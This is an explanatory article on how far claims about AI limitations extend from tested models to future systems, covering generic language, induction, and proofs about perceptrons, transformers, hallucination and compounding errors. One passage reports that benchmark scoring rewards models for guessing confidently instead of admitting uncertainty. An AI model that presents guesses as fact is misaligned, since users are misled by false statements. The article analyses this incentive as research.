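# Which AI systems does a claimed limitation apply to? Generalising from current models to future AI

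## What a claim about an AI limitation refers to

A claim about an AI limitation is a statement that a particular AI system, or a kind of AI system, cannot do a particular thing. People base these claims on tests of existing systems, mathematical proofs, or arguments about what a kind of system lacks. They have made such claims for about as long as electronic computers have existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) listed more than a dozen, including that no machine would ever learn from experience, use words properly or do something really new. Most current claims are about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

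The scope of a claim is the set of systems, settings and dates it covers. Two people can agree on every detail of a test result and still disagree about the scope of a claim based on it. This disagreement matters most for systems that nobody has built, because they can't be tested yet.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, give an invented example. Researchers ask GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to diagnose a set of clinical cases without written-out reasoning, tools or web search, and it does badly. The study's abstract reads "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and the claim then appears in medical and policy documents. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, since the researchers reported what they measured and a doctor who has only the abstract draws a reasonable conclusion from it. But the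 abstract leaves out which model was tested and how the researchers had set it up. The result is a class-level claim, a conclusion about "AI" or "language models" in general drawn from tests on particular models. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts in this literature make one. They also caution that a model's distance from the best available one does not measure how wrong the study is, and that a stronger model with tools might fail the same cases. The general claim could therefore be true, although the study does not establish it.

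### How developers build a language model, and what they change

A language model is a neural network, which is made of many layers of simple, connected calculating units. The connections have strengths, called weights, that are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Most leading models use an architecture, or basic design, called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention picks out the parts of the input most relevant to the word being processed.

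The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI development in stages. Developers collect and clean a very large body of text. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Post-training then adjusts the model's weights further. Developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the right answer to a maths problem. Finally, they build a product around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Some systems include a scaffold, software that lets a model plan, use tools, check its work or run in several copies.

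Any of these can change between one generation and the next. For years the main change was scale, with bigger models, more data and more computing power. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power used while the model answers. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to use this extra computing power to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. Their example is a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning steps answers "sugar cube". A reasoning model checks a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against each line, and settles on the coffee bean.

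A developer can also change what a system does without changing the weights. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the same pre-trained model can support qualitatively different systems depending on how developers adapt and wrap it. The configuration is everything besides the weights that affects a result: the prompt, the reasoning setting, the tools, the limit on output length, and the surrounding software.

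### Levels of scope

The failed diagnosis test can support sentences of very different width.

| Level | The claim at this level | What it takes in beyond the test |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one configuration, one date | GPT-4o mini, without reasoning or tools, failed these cases in a given month | Nothing |
| A model family | OpenAI's GPT models cannot diagnose | Larger siblings, successors, other configurations |
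| An architecture | Transformers cannot diagnose | Every developer, size and training set |
| A training approach | Systems that learn by predicting text cannot diagnose | Other architectures with the same training |
| All digital computers | Computers cannot diagnose | Every program that anyone could write |

The middle rows overlap but do not nest neatly, because transformers also recognise images and speech, and developers can train other architectures to predict text. The claim "AI cannot diagnose" does not specify a row, so a reader may take it to refer to any of them.

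At the narrowest level, a claim about an AI limitation reports a test result, and that result is the evidence for it, provided the researchers recorded what they tested. A product name may not be enough to identify the system. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could pass a request to a different model, Opus 4.8, when the request triggered a safeguard. The paper gives "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" as an example of a properly dated observation, and no later model can make it false. "Large language models achieve 68%" applies the same number to a population of models that keeps changing.

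A claim about a family of models has to be tested on other members of the family. This can take little work. GPT-4o mini has a more capable relative, GPT-4o, and the researchers in the example could have run it on the same cases, then switched on whatever tools were available. But even closely related models share some properties and differ in others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examined Pythia, a set of openly available models, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each size came in nine versions with the same training data and different random starting weights. Trott looked for a simple internal component that directs attention to the immediately preceding token. It tended to appear at about the same point in training in all four sizes, after some 2 billion tokens, but its position in the network varied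 a good deal more. The study concerns internal mechanisms, not failures on tasks. Still, models this similar are about the easiest case for generalisation, and even here how well a finding generalised depended on the property being studied.

Claims about an architecture raise a sampling problem. Results from GPT-4 do not automatically hold for Meta's LLaMA or Anthropic's Claude, according to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), because the models differ in training and design details. Trott asks what a representative sample of language models would be, and the field has no settled answer. Researchers cannot sample at random from a list of all possible transformers, as a pollster can from a list of voters, so they test the ones that companies happen to have released. Testing many of these models can show that a failure is common, but showing that it affects every transformer requires a reason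 that applies to them all, such as a proof from the definition of the architecture or a known mechanism that all transformers share.

A claim about a training approach likewise needs a reason based on the training objective. Lin finds that slogans such as "just autocomplete" present something true about pre-training as a complete account of the finished system. An argument that begins "it only learned to predict the next word" must also account for post-training, which changes the same weights, and for tools and scaffolds.

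The broadest claims are about computers in general, and no amount of testing could establish them. Turing noted that a universal digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other machine of its general type if someone writes the right program. The claim that computers cannot diagnose is therefore about all possible programs, and only an argument from principle could support it.

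At every level, a claim becomes broader as time passes. Iacono separates three distances between a test and the present: the days passed, the number and size of releases since, and the changes in the tools and software around the model. So two results of the same age can be very different distances from current systems. How long a claim stays useful also depends on its subject. A statement that a system can or cannot do a task may go out of date with the next release, while a finding about how students come to trust a chatbot may stay informative for years.

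### Structural and contingent limits

A structural limit follows from what defines a kind of system, so it holds for every system of that kind. A contingent limit comes from a system's size, training, data or configuration, so a successor of the same kind may not have it.

Whether a limit is structural or contingent depends on how one describes the kind of system. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that a transformer cannot solve many step-by-step reasoning problems in a single pass through the network. When the model writes out intermediate steps, each new token adds another pass, and the range of problems it can solve in principle grows. The limit is therefore structural for transformers that answer in one pass but contingent for transformers in general, because a change of prompt or training can lift it. The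 unqualified claim that "transformers provably cannot do this" applies the proof too broadly.

Turing discusses an older example of the same error, the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. The claim is true of abstract machines in the sense that they never malfunction, since they are defined that way. But a machine that functions perfectly can still type a false statement such as "0 = 1".

We can't tell how long a limit will matter just from whether it is contingent or structural. A contingent limit can last for many years if nobody finds out how to remove its cause, and engineers can often get round a structural one by giving the task to a tool.

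An AI system's failure may not reveal a limit of any type. Psychologists distinguish performance, what a subject does on a given occasion, from competence, what it could do under ideal conditions. A student may fail an exam on material she knows because she is nervous, or pass one on material she doesn't know by cheating. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to AI, holding that a single test can neither establish a capacity nor prove its absence. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which researchers asked models whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, and also measured which sentence the models assigned a higher probability. The probabilities often showed more grammatical knowledge than the answers did, because answering a question about grammar is an extra demand.

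Applied loosely, this distinction could be used to excuse any failure. To prevent this, Millière and Rathkopf require that the obstacle actually lower performance and be independent of the ability being tested. If GPT-4o mini named the right diseases but broke the required answer format, the failure would be excusable, but misreading the laboratory values would not be, because reading them is part of diagnosis.

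### Why generic sentences hide their scope

"Language models fail at diagnosis" is what linguists and philosophers call a generic, a general statement without "all", "most" or "some". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* shows that no fixed proportion makes a generic true. "Ravens are black" is true despite albino ravens, and "ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females do. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" when roughly one tick in a hundred does, but reject "humans are right-handed" when more than nine in ten are. A generic is also never a proper answer to the question "how many?"

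Scientists often use generic statements, which describe a group without saying how many of its members they cover. Lemeire, in *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, cites a count in which 89% of sampled psychology articles had at least one in the title, highlights or abstract. The strength of the claim varies with the subject. "Sound waves carry gravitational mass" applies to every sound wave, while "Americans overestimate social class mobility" reports an average over a population. Readers have to know the field to tell which is meant, and a reader of "language models fail at diagnosis" may not know whether it covers every model, the average model or the one in the study.

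Because the sentence "language models fail at diagnosis" tolerates exceptions, it is hard to refute despite its very wide scope. If someone produces a language model that diagnoses well, a defender of the sentence can treat it as an exception, like the albino raven. On Lemeire's own theory, a scientific sentence of the form "Ks are F" also presents F as one of the properties that make K a scientific kind. If so, the sentence presents failure at diagnosis as part of what language models are, and its grammar alone makes a contingent limit look structural.

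There is experimental evidence that people read generic statements more broadly than past-tense or hedged ones. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 432 people read one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine in three versions: generic ("statins reduce"), past tense, and hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". On a five-point scale of how widely a finding applies, the past tense scored 0.36 points lower than the generic and the hedged version 0.30 lower. Readers also found the past tense very slightly more credible than the generic. Laypeople read generics more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, so experts may not foresee how the public will interpret their generics. Two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave even broader readings. The effects are modest, and none of the sentences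 was about AI.

Chatbots also write generics. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether ten models kept the quantities and past tenses of the papers they summarised, and found that models replaced qualified findings with generic ones. A chatbot can therefore make the same generalisation as the newspaper in the diagnosis example.

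### Turing's diagnosis and the inductive step

Turing called the claims on his list "arguments from various disabilities". He observed that people usually offered no support for them, and he believed most came from induction. A man who has seen thousands of machines, all ugly, limited to one narrow purpose and with little variety in their behaviour, concludes that machines must be like that. Turing compared this reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He traced many of the machines' traits to small storage, and thought the complaint about lack of variety was really a complaint about storage. Until shortly before he wrote, a machine that could store even a thousand digits was very rare.

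This was Turing's conjecture about where the claims came from, not the result of a survey. A claim can be true even if people believe it for a bad reason, so he went on to answer several of the claims individually. He also gave an example of a well-scoped claim. Ada Lovelace had written in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything. The physicist Douglas Hartree took this to mean that the machines built or planned at the time did not seem to have that ability. Turing agreed entirely with this reading, which left open whether later machines could originate something.

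The inductive step goes from "the AI systems tested so far fail at X" to "AI systems, including later ones, fail at X". Whether this inference is good depends on what is being generalised, not on its form. If one pure sample of bismuth melts at 271°C, we can conclude that all pure bismuth does, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element have the same melting point. A sample of wax that melts at 91°C tells us very little about other waxes, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Among language models, limits that follow from the definition of an architecture generalise like the melting point of bismuth, while scores on a diagnosis test, on present knowledge, generalise much more like the melting point of wax.

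Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but every one is also "grue", an invented word that applies to things examined before some future date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Both descriptions fit all the evidence, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. The same problem arises, less artificially, with test results. The failed diagnoses fit "language models fail", "small models fail" and "models without tools fail" equally well, and testing the same GPT-4o mini on a thousand more cases would not show which description is right.

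Other evidence can. Reynolds names four sources of support for extending a result:

- tests on the systems the claim is about
- deliberate variation of the features that might matter
- background knowledge of which differences are likely to count
- repetition at a new level, such as another developer or a later generation

The first is unavailable for future systems by definition. Turning reasoning on, adding a search tool and moving to a larger model would each rule out a rival description of the diagnosis result. Testing more systems helps only if they differ in ways that could affect the result. Ten models trained on similar data, all answering without tools, provide closer to one piece of evidence than ten. Similarly, the thousands of machines in Turing's example all had small storage.

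Generalising a limitation from current models to future ones is sound when someone can name the cause of the failure and has reason to think later systems will share it. A proof can supply both the cause and the reason for systems that meet its assumptions. If the cause is unknown, the best evidence is that the failure has persisted through changes in size, data, training and configuration. The next model will then probably fail too, though this is less certain for each model after it.

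Claims of success need the same support. Makers of legal research software advertised their products as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements), reasoning that the products look up real documents before answering. A later evaluation that Reynolds cites tested the products and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

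## Mathematical proofs of limits and the assumptions that bound them

A mathematical proof, unlike a test, can show that an AI system nobody has built yet will lack an ability. A theorem about a limit has the form "no system with these properties can do this task", and it implies nothing about a system that lacks even one of the properties. Applying a theorem to a real product therefore requires checking that the product has all the properties and that the task in the theorem is the one people care about.

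### The perceptron and exclusive-or

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. Its output unit multiplies each input by a weight, which is adjusted in training, then adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. In *Perceptrons* (1969), the MIT AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved theorems about these devices, which they called "the simplest learning machines". The best-known limit is that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on.

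A unit with inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and threshold θ outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. For the unit to compute XOR, its weights and threshold must satisfy four conditions at once.

| x₁, x₂ | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The top row requires θ to be zero or more, so 2θ ≥ θ and therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ. The bottom row requires the opposite. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

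This proof applies to every single-layer perceptron, including any built in the future, but it does not apply once a hidden unit is added between the inputs and the output. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the smallest network that can compute XOR. Its hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on. The output unit receives each input with weight 1 and the hidden unit with weight −2, and has a threshold of 0.5. With one input on, the total is 1, so the output is 1. With both on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and with neither on it is also 0, so the output is 0 in both cases.

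Most of the book is about larger machines, in which a layer of fixed detectors sits between an image and the output unit, and each detector is connected to only a small part of the image. One of the problems it covers is parity, deciding whether the number of lit points is odd or even. XOR is parity for two points. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can compute parity only if at least one detector is connected to the whole image. For connectedness, deciding whether the lit points form a single object, the number of points a detector must be connected to grows with the image and reaches many hundreds for an image of 100 by 100 points. The parity theorem applied to a real machine of the time, Rosenblatt's Mark I, which had 400 input points and 512 detectors, each connected to at most 40 points.

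The theorems did not cover networks with several trainable layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for those networks, and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Researchers already knew that hidden units could solve XOR, but they lacked a good way to train them. Backpropagation, a method that works out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error, became a popular way to do this in the 1980s, and today's language models have many trained layers. The 1969 theorems still hold, but the judgement about multilayer networks turned out to be wrong.

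Neural network research was already in crisis by 1965 or 1966, according to Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants. People often credit the book with ending this research for more than a decade, but two of the main groups, Bernard Widrow's and one at the research institute SRI, had moved to other work before it came out, and Rosenblatt was struggling to get large grants. Olazaran calls the book the "last push". In the "official" reading, the proofs had shown that neural networks were a dead end. In a later article, Olazaran traces this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming computers with explicit rules.

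In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh disputes the broader claim that AI as a whole shrank in the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, a professional group for AI researchers, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Those figures cover all of AI, so they are compatible with a decline in neural network research. In the *Foreword* to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) considers whether the book killed that research to be the wrong question, and finds it more useful to ask what Minsky and Papert understood that the field was missing.

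### Transformers that answer in a single pass

Theorists have since proved limits for transformers by comparing them with circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates on the same level can work in parallel, so depth measures how many operations must happen one after another. A complexity class is a set of problems that a given type of circuit or program can solve as the input length, n, grows.

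| Class | Problems in it can be solved by |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits with majority gates added, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1 |
| NC¹ | Circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows in proportion to log n |
| L | Programs whose working memory grows in proportion to log n |
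| P | Programs whose running time is at most polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ |

The circuits must also have polynomial size, and in the uniform versions of these classes a single simple recipe must generate the circuits for all input lengths. The logarithm, log n, grows very slowly, since doubling the input length adds only one to it (in base 2). Each class contains the ones above it in the table. Mathematicians have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026), a survey, lists whether TC⁰ and P are the same as an open question. Most theorists believe TC⁰ and P are different.

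Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it has a fixed number of layers, stores numbers with about log n bits for an input of length n, and answers immediately after reading its input. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel, and a threshold circuit of fixed depth can reproduce what one layer does. Stacking the circuits for 10 or 100 layers still gives a fixed depth, so adding layers doesn't help as long as their number stays fixed while the inputs get longer. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no transformer of this type can solve systems of linear equations exactly at every size.

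Whether this bound covers a real system depends on several conditions, including one on precision. Raising the precision does little to help models escape the bound. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) showed that it holds even at precision far beyond what is practical. Real models use a fixed number of bits, typically 16 or 32, which is more restrictive than log n bits on very long inputs. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with fixed precision fall into AC⁰. That class does not contain parity, the problem from *Perceptrons*, so a fixed-precision transformer that answers in one pass cannot compute parity for inputs of every length. This result does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

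The theorem also applies only to inputs above a certain length, which it does not specify. GPT-3, a model from 2020, could process at most 2,048 tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their results do not rule out a practical transformer solving hard problems at small sizes. The theorem concerns only perfect solutions, so a model that gives the right answer 99.9% of the time does not contradict it and would be good enough for many purposes.

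Most products do not meet the single-pass condition. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their formal set-up excludes transformers that read their own earlier output. It covers a transformer that labels an email as spam or not spam in one pass, but not a chatbot that writes a paragraph, because the chatbot reads the words it has already written before producing the next one.

Merrill and Sabharwal also suggested a broader principle, the "parallelism tradeoff", which holds that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Developers value parallelism because it makes training on a massive scale possible, so the principle, if true, would apply well beyond transformers. However, they presented it as speculation, and it is less certain than their theorem.

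### How intermediate steps raise the bound

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) also found that how much a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. The table combines their results with those in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. The middle column gives the rough number of steps for an input of 1,000 tokens.

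| Growth in the number of steps | Steps at n = 1,000 | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| log n | 10 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| n | 1,000 | All regular languages, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

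A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading the input once. Parity is an example, since the machine only needs to track whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. A transformer can do the same by writing a running tally. Some regular languages are among the hardest problems in NC¹, so a transformer without intermediate steps can recognise every regular language only if TC⁰ equals NC¹. According to *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), the two classes are widely believed to be different, but this is unproved.

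The proof that more steps give more power has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, moving one cell at a time. The transformer has no tape, so it writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the symbol written and the direction of the move. To find out what is on the tape at the current position, it:

1. adds up all the earlier moves to get the position,
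2. finds the last time the machine was there,
3. looks up the symbol it wrote at that time.

The text the model has already written serves as its memory.

These positive results also rest on assumptions, and they show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. They add that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical, since n² steps on a 1,000-token input would take a million passes through the network. For reasoning models, the bound still affects how much computation a problem takes. Each pass is limited to TC⁰, so a problem that needs many steps in sequence will need many tokens, or a tool that does the calculation instead.

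### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

The transformer bounds stop applying when a developer changes how the model answers. By contrast, *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) aims to prove a limit that no design change could remove. It defines a hallucination as any mismatch between the output of a computable language model and that of a computable "ground truth" function, which gives the right answer to each prompt. It shows that no model can learn every computable function, so every model will hallucinate on some ground truth.

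The proof uses a diagonal argument. In its simplest form, the argument starts with any program that answers prompts and defines the "true" answer to each prompt as something other than the program's output, so the program is wrong on every prompt. These true answers are computable, because a computer can run the program and change the result. To cover a model that changes during training, the proof numbers the prompts and the training stages. It then makes the true answer to the tenth prompt, for example, differ from the answers that the first ten stages give. Every stage is therefore wrong on all but a finite number of prompts.

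The argument applies beyond language models. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) restates the theorem as holding for any computable model, whatever its architecture, training method, prompts or data. The theorem also covers search engines and spreadsheets, and it would cover people if a computer could in principle calculate their answers. Because the theorem is so general, it can't explain why chatbots invent facts more often than search engines do. The taxonomy concludes that models need outside help, such as looking up documents, but a model combined with a fixed database is also a computable system, so the same argument can produce a ground truth that the combination gets wrong.

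The theorem also doesn't show how often hallucinations occur. A model could fail on infinitely many prompts that nobody ever sends, such as those longer than a billion words. Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the impossibility result but argue that the probability of a hallucination can still be made negligible with enough good training data.

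Allowing a system to abstain changes the result more fundamentally. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the ground truth contains an answer, but in ordinary use a hallucination is a false statement presented as fact. A computable program that replies "I don't know" to every prompt never hallucinates in the ordinary sense, so no theorem can show that every computable system does. That program is useless, but one that answered only when it had verified the answer would also never hallucinate, and it would be useful in some fields. The proof establishes instead that no system can answer every possible question correctly.

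Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study a failure closer to the one users complain about. They asked three popular language models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. A model can't work out a fact like this from a rule, and the fact may appear only once in the training text, or not at all. They show that the objectives used in training would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. Their analysis does not depend on transformers or on predicting the next word, and it extends to reasoning models and to models that search for documents. It still covers fewer systems than Xu and colleagues' theorem, because it applies only to those trained in a certain way.

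Kalai and colleagues also consider why hallucination persists after further training, and partly attribute it to how developers score models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a model with only a 10% chance of guessing correctly gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so it scores higher than it would by abstaining. If a wrong answer costs one point, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and abstaining scores higher. Developers can change the scoring, so this cause of hallucination is not inevitable.

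These proofs are hard to compare because they use the word "hallucination" for different things. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the distribution of documents the model learns from. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

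### Proofs about human-level intelligence

Some arguments concern intelligence as a whole. The philosopher John Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, based one on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system with mechanically checkable rules and enough arithmetic has a true statement it cannot prove. They argued that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so the human mind cannot be such a system. The standard reply, associated with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that the mathematician knows only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, which the system can also prove. To know that the statement is true, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody has shown that people can know this of a system complex enough to match their own reasoning. Nor has anyone shown that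 human reasoning is consistent. Turing had made a related point in 1950, that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines.

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues offered a proof about learning instead. They imagined an engineer with ideal conditions, including as many examples as needed of how people behave in different situations. The engineer has to produce a program that behaves like a human noticeably more often than chance would. They argued that this problem is intractable, meaning that under standard assumptions the time needed grows faster than any polynomial as the problem gets larger. They concluded that nobody can build human-like AI in a practical amount of time by having a program learn from data.

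In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) replied that the proof does not establish this. The abstract and introduction refer to the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof in the appendix allows any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. Some of these are very hard to learn, for example because the answers are encrypted. Others, such as the behaviour of a thermostat, are easy to learn, so the proof does not show that human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

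To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour has the features that make a distribution hard to learn. Guerzhoy sees two barriers to this. A proof needs a precise definition of "human-like", and each learning system has inductive biases, tendencies to prefer some patterns over others, that can make a problem easier than its worst case. He does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no proof shows human-level AI to be inevitable.

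In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture. They emphasise non-ergodic environments, where, roughly, averages over past observations need not describe what happens later. Even if an exact model of a person is impossible, their conclusion also requires showing that a machine needs one to match what people can do. Chess programs beat the best players without modelling their brains. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that rising benchmark scores are unreliable, since test questions leak into training data and developers optimise for the tests. That would weaken the evidence for current abilities, but it would not show that an ability is impossible.

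### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has used a much simpler formula as part of a wider case against language models. In talks from 2023 he argued that a model which produces its answer one token at a time has some probability, e, of going wrong at each token. If the errors are independent and a wrong step can never be put right, the probability that an answer of n steps is correct is

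(1 − e)ⁿ.

A model with a 1% error rate per step completes 10 steps correctly about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).

The arithmetic is correct, but the result is very sensitive to the error rate, e. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is 37%, and at 0.01% it is 90%. The formula shows that for any fixed error rate above zero, success becomes unlikely if the task is long enough, but it doesn't give the next model's error rate. Applying it also requires defining a step, since many token choices, such as "big" or "large", can't make an answer wrong.

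The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. Suppose a checker examines each step, catches a fraction c of the errors and never rejects a correct step. When it finds an error, the model retries the step, with the same independent chance of a mistake, e = 1%. The error rate per step after checking is e(1 − c) / (1 − ec), which gives these results for a task of 1,000 steps.

| Share of errors caught | Chance that all 1,000 steps are correct |
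|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Voting has a similar effect. If a system makes five independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer, a step goes wrong only when at least three attempts fail. If each attempt has a 1% chance of failing, this happens about once in 100,000 steps, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps is again about 99%. A system using step-by-step voting has completed a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million steps without an error.

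These calculations assume that repeated attempts fail independently, which is often false. If a model has learned something incorrectly, it may repeat the same mistake in all five attempts, and a checker based on the same model may accept it. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of being one that the model always gets wrong. The chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly is then at most 37%, however many votes are taken. Checking also works best where a mistake is easy to recognise and undo, as when a program fails its tests. A system that has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file may detect the mistake but be unable to correct it, so LeCun's assumption holds for such actions.

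## Arguments that a whole kind of system will never do something

LeCun's formula is part of a longer argument that language models are the wrong kind of system for human-level intelligence. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers have made several arguments of this type, which start from something a kind of system lacks, such as a body or contact with the world, and conclude that no system of that kind will ever have some ability. Critics rarely define their terms as precisely as a theorem does, so readers have to work out which systems they mean, which ability they say those systems will never have and why, and what result would count against the claim.

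### Dreyfus on rule-based AI

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the best-known early argument of this kind in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that symbolic AI, which consists of programs made of explicit rules, could not have the everyday intelligence people use to handle open-ended situations. In his view, much of what people know is know-how that comes from having a body and living among others, and nobody can write it all out as rules. For example, "stand a metre from the person you are talking to" has exceptions for crowded trains, noisy rooms and close friends. A programmer could add a rule for each exception, but those rules would have exceptions too, and people cope without consulting such a list.

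A program made only of explicit rules that handled everyday situations as well as people do would count against Dreyfus's claim. Nobody has built one. But his argument about explicit rules does not carry over to neural networks, which get their weights from training. In the introduction to a 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoided some of his objections, but he gave other reasons for doubting that they would generalise as people do, including their lack of human bodies and needs.

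### Learning meaning from text alone

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a language model, which they define as any system trained only to predict strings of text, cannot learn meaning. They distinguish meaning from form, which is observable language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use the expression to get across. For example, "Open the window!" can be paired with the wish that somebody open a particular window. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Text contains only form, so Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained on nothing else cannot learn which intents go with which expressions.

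Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but it may satisfy her by replying "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus fails here because a useful answer requires connecting the words to real things.

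A second thought experiment replaces English with the programming language Java. The model is trained on a huge collection of programs but never sees a compiler, an input or an output. The meaning of a program is what it does when it runs, and Bender and Koller argue that the model could not learn this from the code alone.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, finds the core argument convincing on some mainstream definitions of meaning, but not all. If meaning is a relation between language and the world outside it, a system that only deals with language has no access to meaning. But he adds that this implies nothing about how well the system will do on tasks that consist entirely of text. A translation program could build a detailed internal model of the world from text alone and consult it for every sentence. It would still be translating "without meaning" in this sense, but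 its translations could be excellent.

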